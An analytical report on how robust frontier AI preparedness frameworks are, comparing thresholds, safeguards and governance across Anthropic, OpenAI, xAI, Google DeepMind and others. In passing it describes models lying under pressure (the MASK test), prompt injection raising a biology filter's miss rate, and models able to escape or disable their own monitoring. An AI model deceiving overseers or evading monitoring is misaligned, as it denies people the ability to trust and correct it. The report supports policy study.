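# What Makes a Frontier AI Preparedness Framework Robust: Specificity, Conservatism and Binding Force

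## What a preparedness framework is and how to judge one

A preparedness framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, what level of each capability will require it to act, and what it will then do. Developers also call these documents responsible scaling policies or frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and mostly leave everyday harms to other policies. They began as voluntary promises that each company writes, interprets and can revise itself. Only some of those promises would stop a company from doing something it wanted to do, and it can be hard to tell which ones from the text.

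### The if-then structure

Suppose a developer worries about attacks on water supplies. The capability it fears is a model that could break into a treatment plant's control system without human guidance, so it tests the model on twenty simulated plants. Before the test, staff give the model hacking tools, remove its training to refuse such work, and allow it many attempts at each plant. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Without it, a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard.

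The developer believes that real danger begins when a model can take over about ten of the twenty plants. It sets its capability threshold, the level at which new safeguards are required, at five. The gap between five and ten is a safety buffer, in case the test misses some of the model's abilities or new tools soon make the same model better at taking over plants.

Now suppose a new model takes over six plants. The developer has promised two safeguards in advance: monitoring that blocks attacks on industrial control systems, and secure storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). If both work, the developer may release the model and accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains despite the safeguards. If the monitoring is not ready, the developer keeps the model in the laboratory. If the storage is not ready, even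 keeping the model is dangerous, and a strict framework would require the developer to stop training more capable models until the storage is secure. "Safeguard" covers all of these measures, including the halt in training.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) uses the term "tripwire capability" for the ability that triggers the need for safeguards. If-then commitments are attractive partly because a developer whose models never come near the tripwire never has to pay for the difficult safeguards.

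Real thresholds often concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Our developer could measure uplift by having two groups of junior engineers attack the simulated plants, one with the model and the other with a search engine. It could also set a risk threshold, such as that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by more than one in a thousand. A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it directly limits the harm people care about, but it is very hard to check. One sensible compromise is to set the risk threshold first, derive capability thresholds from it, and base most decisions on those. A developer might then explain its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

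### From one proposal to twelve policies

The general scheme goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which this non-profit tester of dangerous capabilities published on 26 September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. It asked a developer to write down five things:

- limits: which observations would show that going further is unsafe;
- protections: which safeguards it needs in order to contain catastrophic risks;
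- evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs;
- response: whether it is prepared to pause if safeguards fall behind;
- accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word, and that it does not rush or hide changes to the policy.

METR hoped to win over both those who wanted a moratorium on AI development and those who thought it too early to worry. Development would halt where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue elsewhere, but this depends heavily on the tests being accurate. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

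Anthropic had published the first such policy a few days earlier, with help from ARC Evals. The policy used AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. Level 3 covered systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy. The company acknowledged that the scheme implicitly required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

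OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI would score models in each of several risk categories. Based on their scores after safeguards, it would deploy only models at "medium" or below and further develop only those at "high" or below. *Scaling AI Safely*, a 2024 policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, prefers OpenAI's name for the whole class of documents, arguing that "responsible scaling" takes the scaling for granted.

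Governments took up the idea next. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework before a summit in France in early 2025, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds. The announcement mentions no penalty for a company that misses the date.

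The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve published policies, ten of them from original signatories of the Seoul commitments. METR also mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung. Its list does not include Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Four more companies had joined the commitments since Seoul.

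METR looks for nine common elements in twelve policies. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a provision for updates, and eleven include security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine state when testing will happen. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include full elicitation of a model's capabilities, the lowest count of the nine elements. This is worrying because every threshold depends on tests that find what a model can do.

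These counts record only whether a policy contains an element. The eight policies with conditions for halting development include those of NVIDIA and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 must pause further work on capabilities if it cannot reach the security level that its framework requires. NVIDIA's policy is included because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". An outsider could tell if G42 broke its commitment, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell if NVIDIA did. The policies also change. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its index, *Published company policies*, has since been updated to list version 3.1.

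### Nine criteria and a verdict

The Federation of American Scientists wrote its report after NIST, the US standards agency, called for comments. It proposed nine criteria for a robust framework, applied them to the 2023 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and stressed that no existing framework met all or even most of them. The right-hand column below sorts the nine criteria under three headings: specificity, conservatism and binding force.

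| The Federation's criterion | Its finding on the two 2023 policies | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the breadth of catastrophic risks | OpenAI tracks persuasion and promises to look for unknown risks; Anthropic does not mention persuasion as such | None |
| State the acceptable level of risk, as likelihood and severity | Neither company does | Specificity |
| Define capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible | Both rely on qualitative wording | Specificity |
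| Describe evaluation procedures in detail | Anthropic gives clear tasks for autonomy but little on misuse; OpenAI offers a mock scorecard | Specificity |
| Commit in advance to safeguards for each threshold | Both do | Specificity |
| Choose safeguards that would in fact prevent catastrophe | Both should be more cautious | Conservatism |
| Add governance that makes the company keep its commitments | Both have structures for this; Anthropic's also has an emergency exception | Binding force |
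| Provide for regular updates | Both do | None |
| Publish most results and methods for models above the lowest risk level | Anthropic promises to where possible; OpenAI does not promise to publish its scorecards | Binding force |

The Federation of American Scientists called both policies net-positive and thought that developers without one should consider adopting one, but it judged the texts "underspecified and insufficiently conservative". It also said they dealt poorly with structural risks, which build up from many companies' systems together, as climate change does from many companies' emissions.

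Four of the nine criteria concern specificity, meaning how much a developer writes down. Only one directly concerns whether the safeguards are strong enough, though half of the verdict depends on it. Under that criterion the Federation objected, among other things, that a model at OpenAI's top threshold for autonomy could by definition already escape. It also objected to Anthropic's security standard. Anthropic promised that at level 3 non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal a model's weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. The Federation reasoned that if states seek out dangerous tools, a cautious developer would make theft unlikely for any attacker. That is a fair point about the aim, although keeping out a determined state is far more expensive than keeping out criminals.

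A framework's breadth and its provision for updates fit none of the three headings. A framework can be precise, cautious and binding on biological weapons but omit cyberattacks altogether. A procedure that lets a developer tighten a threshold as the science improves also lets it loosen one that has become inconvenient, so the presence of an update clause is very little evidence that a framework is robust. Rules about who must approve a change belong under binding force.

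### Three criteria, with a test for each

Specificity is how well an outsider could tell from the text whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the promised safeguard is in place. The test is whether two informed outsiders, each given the framework and the evaluation results, would independently agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The two outsiders would agree about the invented developer's threshold, because applying it only requires counting to five. They might well disagree about Anthropic's level 3 in 2023, because the Federation could find no definition of a "substantial" increase in risk. The second version of OpenAI's framework is more specific. According to METR's extract, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background,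 compared with the tools available in 2021. The outsiders would then know whom to test and what baseline to use, but they could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

Conservatism is how far triggers and safeguards err towards acting too early rather than too late. A reader can test for it by assuming that the developer has made a mistake and asking whether the safeguards would still be in place before the harm. For example, the testers of the water-plant model might use poor tools and record four takeovers when the model is capable of eight. The developer would not notice that the model had crossed its threshold, but the model would still be short of the danger level of ten, and a better test next time might catch the error. If the model were capable of twelve, the buffer would be too small.

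Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a framework should estimate the chances of failing to foresee a dangerous capability, failing to detect it, and having no adequate safeguard against it, as well as the risk that would remain after all available safeguards. They reviewed five public frameworks and found that companies almost never address these questions. Asking for all of these estimates may be too much, because any estimate of the chance of missing something unforeseen would be little better than a guess. But a developer could still say how large an error its buffer would absorb.

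Caution also has drawbacks. METR warned in 2023 that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. A threshold that every new model trips will be expensive and persuade fewer people each time, and the pressure to waive it will grow.

Binding force is whatever prevents a developer from ignoring, waiving or rewriting a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, or creates serious consequences for doing so. The test is to imagine that a safeguard needs three more months of work while a rival will launch in one, and ask who could waive the commitment, who would find out, and what consequences the people who waived it would face.

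The frameworks assign authority differently. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, as METR excerpts it, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept residual risks, after advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's first policy, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Both arrangements are internal, and a stronger one might add a law with penalties or an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside the developer with employee-like access.

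A competitor clause weakens a framework's binding force by allowing a developer to relax its safeguards, or not to pause, because of what rivals do. METR's proposal included one because a pause by careful developers alone might let careless ones take the lead. But it required the developer first to exhaust other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. Such a statement would badly damage a company, so the framework keeps some binding force under these conditions, but would keep very little without them.

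In September 2024, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a grading rubric that divides the assessment differently, into seven criteria with 21 indicators to make them concrete. Assessors grade a framework from A to F on each criterion. They could do this through surveys, audits, or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds.

| GovAI criterion | What it asks | Nearest of the three |
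|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the developer followed it? | Conservatism |
| Robustness | Would it still do so if circumstances or assumptions changed? | Conservatism |
| Feasibility | Can the developer do what it promises? | None |
| Compliance | Is the developer likely to do it? | Binding force |
| Empowerment | Do the people responsible have the authority and means? | Binding force |
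| Transparency | Is it clear what the developer has committed to, and why? | Specificity, in part |
| External scrutiny | Do outsiders examine the framework and the developer's adherence to it? | Binding force |

The rubric covers a company's internal practices in more detail than the Federation's list does, but it has no separate heading for specificity. Its main addition is feasibility. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its level 4 safeguards, which it had not yet drafted, might need assurance methods that were unsolved research problems. A developer that promises the impossible will eventually have to stop work or rewrite the promise, and rewriting is easier. Feasibility therefore matters here mainly because an infeasible promise is an early sign of weak binding force.

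### Why no criterion is enough alone

Raising the water-plant threshold from five takeovers to twenty would leave the framework just as precise, but it would then permit the release of a model that can take over nineteen plants. The non-profit SaferAI, which scored twelve published frameworks, acknowledges in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that its method has this limit. A company can earn a good mark for defining its thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous capability before deployment. It can also earn a good mark for promising outside audits and then choose auditors with too little expertise or independence.

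Caution alone is also not enough. Suppose the developer lowers its threshold to a single plant and promises excellent safeguards, but lets its chief executive set the policy aside whenever a rival comes close. The developer will then abandon its caution the first time a delay is expensive.

Suppose a legislature makes the framework enforceable, with heavy fines, but the framework only requires the developer to take appropriate measures against serious cyber risk. A prosecutor would have to show that the measures were not appropriate, without a standard in the document for judging them. The developer could do almost anything without clearly breaching this legally binding duty. The Federation makes the related point that public commitments hold companies to account more effectively when thresholds are specific, tests are good and reporting is open.

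### Precision in a young science

The obvious remedy is more numbers, and the Federation asked for them "to the extent possible". But in the same passage it worried that researchers had little empirical understanding of how likely these harms were, and that developers might "check the boxes", which could soon become obsolete, instead of using their judgement about when a capability is dangerous. For example, if a model took over four water plants, one short of the threshold, by a method that nobody on the team understood, a developer that only checked boxes would release it.

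Thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, have the same problem. Some participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) liked them because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. Others thought they were easy to game and would quickly become ineffective. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. They did not agree on what companies should do when a model breaches a threshold, so the "then" half of the if-then commitment is also unsettled.

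Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework because they allow flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. This defence is reasonable but also convenient, because wording loose enough to let an honest developer respond to a surprise also lets a hurried one explain away a bad result. The Federation noted that because safeguards can be costly, developers have an incentive to use ambiguity to avoid them.

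A framework's robustness depends heavily on whether discretion can only add to its requirements or can also relax them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had reached four times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or once six months of other improvements had accumulated. The company's responsible scaling officer could also order an assessment at any time, so discretion could only add to the required minimum. OpenAI's provision for accepting residual risk, by contrast, lets its leadership proceed with less protection than its advisers recommend.

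Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to give developers discretion to add tests and safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let them drop any, because the executive who decides may know little more than the people who wrote the threshold and also has a launch to consider. Evidence may still show that a threshold was needlessly low. Magic, a developer of coding models, may raise its threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe, but only with its board's approval and after advice from outside specialists in security and AI safety.

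## Twelve published frameworks scored for specificity

One rough way to measure how much discretion a developer has kept is to check what each sentence of its framework commits it to. Researchers at SaferAI did this for twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and later revised. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores.

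### From a sentence to a mark

Each mark is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the topic, 25% for a partial treatment with sparse detail, and 100% only for an exemplary one. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher marked three of the four groups of criteria, another marked the fourth, and two colleagues then checked all the marks for consistency.

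SaferAI gave Amazon's framework 25% on the criterion that a company define its capability thresholds in numbers. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a model that gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", enough for a non-expert to produce and deploy such a weapon reliably. Its threshold for cyberattacks uses the same phrase. Amazon got some credit for explaining that a controlled trial can measure uplift, because a trial produces a number. But it never states what number would count as material, so two outsiders could read the same trial and disagree about whether, say, a 30% improvement met the threshold.

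This criterion is worth about 2% of the total, and a perfect mark would have raised Amazon's overall score by less than two points. Under this method, a single vague or precise phrase cannot change a company's overall score by much.

Amazon's framework is much more specific about its safeguards than about what would trigger them. It spends nearly three pages on model security and names the encryption standard Amazon uses. SaferAI gave it 90% for defining these measures, the highest mark of the twelve. An auditor could check the encryption but not whether a trial result crosses a threshold, because Amazon has not set one.

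### The scores, and the gap in governance

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. The last three were Magic (11%), the South Korean internet company Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%), which sells language models to businesses. The median was 18%, which on SaferAI's scale lies between a bare acknowledgement and a partial treatment. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

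The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | What it covers | Median | Composite | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and modelling how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Stating how much risk is acceptable, and setting thresholds to match | 17% | 39% | 22 |
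| Risk treatment | Specifying safeguards, testing them and monitoring them | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges, who audits and who is told | 20% | 75% | 55 |

SaferAI suggests that governance has the largest gap because its methods already exist. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and most AI developers could improve their governance by copying them. Nobody has a settled method for stating the acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe, so even the best marks for risk analysis are low, and improving it may need new science.

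This is plausible, but part of the gap comes from how the composite works. Anthropic earned 75% for its responsible scaling officer, G42 earned 90% for a risk committee of managers, and OpenAI earned 90% for its internal advisory group. The median mark was 0% for both a risk officer and a management committee. The composite company has all three, although their work overlaps and a sensible developer might want only one or two. A realistic target for governance is probably somewhat below 75%.

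Another reason for caution is that 16 of the 65 best marks went to companies outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can promise a great deal without taking on much burden, a possibility SaferAI itself raises.

### Wording that leaves the choice open

No company scored above 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short. Much of the problem is the word "may", as when Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its response to a dangerous result "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The three researchers whose critique MIRI published pointed out that this wording lets the company continue both while it considers its safeguards inadequate. The sentence adds almost nothing, because a developer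 can pause its own work with or without a policy.

The phrase "as appropriate" has a similar effect. G42 will seek outside expert advice on its capability and safeguard assessments "as deemed appropriate", so an outsider who knew it had sought none could not say it had broken its commitment.

Some developers also promise to work out their safeguards later. Anthropic promised to develop "plans to audit and assess" its security programme. Google DeepMind wrote of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations", and for models that might undermine human control it was "actively researching approaches". The median mark for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Developers have a legitimate reason to defer these decisions, because nobody yet knows which safeguards would work. They can still make a firm promise by committing to go no further until the safeguard exists. But if the safeguard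 is undecided and the halt is optional, the "then" half of the commitment requires nothing of the developer.

The twelve companies also scored poorly on stating how much risk they would accept, with none reaching 25%. OpenAI defines severe harm fairly clearly, as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either the risk or the harm. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past them succeed.

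More precise wording is possible. OpenAI's framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is crossed when progress equivalent to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. People could disagree about what counts as equivalent progress, but they could measure the progress itself.

Some thresholds also depend on what rivals have released. Meta's top threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If another company had already released a model that could do the same, Meta's model might not reach the threshold. This works much like a competitor clause, except that Meta would never have to announce that it was relying on the exception.

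### Commitments that changed between versions

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was marking them, which let the researchers compare versions.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | Outside teams would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI, law enforcement | It would notify them "immediately" | "We may notify" them |
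| Google DeepMind, AI research threshold | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, safety cases | New testing and threat models "will" lead to updates | Updates "may" follow "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, rivals | No provision | It may weigh how much risk it adds relative to competitors |

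SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. It acknowledges that a company might simplify its public text while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice, but outsiders cannot tell without a log of changes and the reasons for them. xAI's changes are partly excusable because its February 2025 text was openly a draft. Google DeepMind's change to its research threshold is harder to excuse because the company had already found a number, and the later version is less precise about the same capability.

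OpenAI's second framework also dropped the safety drills and the dedicated effort to find new categories of risk that were in the first, and it added a competitor clause. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite went further than any of these changes, but the company published its reasons at length.

### One framework, clause by clause

SaferAI's scores measure whether a provision exists and how fully a company describes it, but they are a weaker measure of whether the provision could stop anyone. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines that question for OpenAI's April 2025 version, using affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do. The paper classifies the framework's clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. Only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed.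 A locked gate, for example, refuses entry, while a sign can only request that people keep out.

They found no demands in the framework. It requests evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but only research, without systematic evaluation, on nuclear and radiological weapons. The difference from SaferAI's approach is clearest in the clauses about who decides.

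| What OpenAI's framework provides | Coggins and colleagues | Nearest SaferAI mark |
|---|---|---|
| An internal advisory group reviews test results and recommends safeguards | Requests | 90% for an advisory committee |
| The chief executive may reject the advice, or decide without the group | Allows | 50% for people who can challenge management |
| A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them | Requests | 90% for board oversight |

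OpenAI's advisory group is among the best described in the industry, but it can only advise. Coggins and colleagues identified only one thing that the framework rules out, and it works against caution. The group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a decision by the chief executive.

OpenAI's competitor clause says that OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The announcement would be embarrassing, which gives the clause some force, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would increase.

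Coggins and colleagues overreach in places. They criticise OpenAI for prioritising only three of the 24 categories in a large catalogue of AI risks, but that catalogue includes unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a framework for catastrophes has little reason to cover. They also take OpenAI's removal of the word "medium" from the text to mean that it "encourages" the release of models with medium-level dangerous capabilities. It would be fairer to conclude that the framework requires no extra safeguards below the "High" level.

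More seriously, they argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is materially only a PDF file. By that standard no voluntary policy could contain a demand, however well drafted, and the method could not distinguish a good policy from a bad one. They also state that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but they cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's founding, which cannot show who sat on it when they wrote in September 2025. Their strongest finding, that one person can overrule or bypass the advisers, depends on neither claim because it comes from OpenAI's own text.

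### Two harsher critics

The MIRI critique covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It accepts that some of the probabilities it asks for would be guesses, but argues that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance. It also argues that once a company publishes its guess, others can challenge it. This is a good argument for publishing an estimate alongside a threshold, but a weaker one for letting the estimate decide a launch, since the people making it would know which answer their employer wanted.

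They also suspect that the vagueness is at least partly deliberate. They argue that an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investors and attract regulators, so companies have a strong incentive not to make one. SaferAI is more charitable and accepts that flexible wording may suit a company still learning how to manage these risks. The incentive is real, but it is hard to tell from vague text whether its writers were evasive or merely unsure.

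The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral received F.

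SaferAI ranked the same five Western companies in almost the same order, swapping only Meta and Google DeepMind, which it scored one point apart. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index bases its framework grade on four indicators with the same names as SaferAI's four groups. The absolute levels differ widely. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, which would be a clear fail in most schools, while the index gave it a respectable B-. The index's grades also reflect more than the frameworks themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a framework, and the Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI had published one and finished just one step above them.

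All four assessments, however, find that executives keep wide discretion over the most important decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group, which Coggins and colleagues also identified using a different method. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. SaferAI and the MIRI critics agree almost completely about the missing numbers, and the index's reviewers ask most of the leading companies for measurable thresholds.

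### How far to trust the marks

A good framework does not guarantee good conduct. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. A low score can also understate what a company does. Google DeepMind's 12% for governance reflects a framework that gives auditors no clear part in these decisions, but Google may still have auditors.

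Companies also earned marks for provisions that may do little. Anthropic earned 75% for outside audits that check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. On halting development, xAI received 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and Meta received the same mark for a clear commitment to stop. A method meant to penalise discretionary language should probably have given xAI a lower mark than Meta.

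SaferAI took its criteria from a risk-management framework based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and three of the study's six authors had helped to write that framework. Those industries can estimate probabilities from decades of accidents and near misses. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so it is unsurprising that none of the twelve frameworks states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. SaferAI calls its standard aspirational, and the 54% composite is a fairer comparison than 100%. Inexperience does not excuse every low mark, however, because all twelve companies also scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which requires no new science.

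Small differences between companies, such as Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, mean little. The scorers discussed their marks until few disagreements remained, which makes the marks consistent but does not show how often two people scoring separately would have agreed. The arithmetic also contains errors. For example, Naver scored 10%, 0% and 0% on the three criteria for capability thresholds but 15% for the group, which no average of those marks could produce. The group is about 5% of the total, so the error moves Naver's overall score by roughly half a point.

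Several of the scorers are advocates. The MIRI critics believe that AI research is very likely to cause an extinction-level disaster, and it is hard to imagine a framework that would satisfy them while development continued. The index's reviewers include the founder of a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. This is a reason to check their work, which is easier with SaferAI, which published the quotation and reasoning behind each mark, than with the Future of Life Institute, which keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

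The developers have defended some of the wording. Google DeepMind says it sets no risk limits for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because those thresholds are exploratory and for illustration only. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous AI because it considers the research on them too immature, but it does not state what evidence would lead it to include them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. These are reasonable grounds for revising a threshold openly, but not for replacing "will" with "may".

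Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its May 2025 policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. SaferAI criticised Meta for not mentioning loss of control, but by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was crediting Meta with provisions on it. The institute also describes Google DeepMind's updated framework as progress because it covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. SaferAI's comparison of versions shows that a framework can cover more risks and still become vaguer about each.

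None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI assessed states the probability of severe harm that the company would accept. This is the safest conclusion about specificity, because anyone can check it in the texts and it doesn't depend on the marks. Without that probability, an outsider may be able to tell that a model has crossed a threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place.

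## Thresholds in numbers: xAI's pass marks and an expected-harm model

A developer can replace words such as "material" or "severe" with numbers in two ways. It can set a pass mark on a test, or it can estimate how much harm a model would add and set a limit on that. xAI set pass marks for its Grok models in 2025 and dropped them within a year. In July 2026 four researchers tried to estimate harm and produced a rough figure for cyberattacks but none for biological weapons.

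### xAI's two pass marks

The *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025) describes "quantitative thresholds" that xAI "may utilize" to manage risk. The framework relies on seven tests, but only two have a pass mark.

| Test | What it measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Internal set of biology and chemistry queries, built with the biosecurity group SecureBio | How often the model answers restricted questions | Below 1 in 20 |
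| MASK | How often the model lies under pressure | Below 1 in 2 |
| Sycophancy test, first used by Anthropic | How often the model adopts a user's wrong answer | None |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical skill in a virology laboratory | None |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | None |
| BioLP-bench | Finding a mistake planted in a laboratory protocol | None |
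| Cybench | Solving 40 professional-level hacking challenges | None |

xAI sets no pass mark for any of the four tests of dangerous ability. Its two pass marks are for behaviour, specifically safeguards and honesty, so a model could become far better at virology without coming any closer to failing either.

xAI had considered marks for ability. In its draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote "X% (e.g. 15%)" for the virology test and "X% (e.g. 65%)" for the biology part of WMDP, and noted that expert virologists average 22.1% on the former. It never filled in the blanks. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), that model scores 54% on the virology test before safeguards, so a mark of 15% would have required safeguards that suppress most of its correct answers.

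### Whether a pass shows low risk

Requiring an answer rate below 1 in 20 does not limit how many times a determined user can ask again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, because some questions will always fail and others will always work.

The framework also doesn't specify whether the 1 in 20 mark covers hostile queries. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter in front of the model missed 3% of restricted biology queries, and 20% when the query came with a prompt injection, which is text written to override the system's instructions. If the model answered every query the filter missed, 3% would meet the mark and 20% would be four times the limit. The model may still refuse some of these queries, so the true answer rates could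 be lower. The Grok 4.20 card gives no miss rate for the filter. It reports only that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests", which an outsider cannot compare with 1 in 20.

MASK is a public test, so its pass mark is easier to check. The model answers a question in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, and the test compares that answer with the belief the model states when asked separately. A response counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the response explicitly contradicts them. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 600 of 1,000 questions and lies on 480 of those. Its dishonesty rate is 48%, so it passes, although it lied on 80% of the questions where its beliefs were consistent. A model could also improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

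Grok 4 scored 43%. Grok 4 Fast scored 47%, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and Grok 4.1 scored 49% in its reasoning mode. With about 1,000 questions, chance can move a score by roughly three points either way, so 49% is too close to the 50% pass mark to show that the true rate is below it. A cautious developer would have required a score far enough below 50% to allow for this variation.

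xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, describes a model for writing software with tools. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that this model scored 71.9% on MASK, missing the pass mark by a long way, and that xAI released it anyway. The post rejects the idea that coding tools are outside the scope of the risk, since the framework's criterion makes no exception for a model's purpose. xAI could point to another clause, which allows that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". But if xAI can set the pass mark aside whenever it sees enough benefit, the mark has very little binding force.

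xAI uses MASK as its only numerical criterion for loss of control, although *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This is slightly too harsh, because people who supervise a model need to be able to trust its reports. But *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, which introduces MASK, describes cases such as professional communication and the reporting of statistics. A model could answer honestly in all of these cases and still be able to disable its own monitoring, an ability MASK does not test.

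### Tests without a mark, and marks without a test

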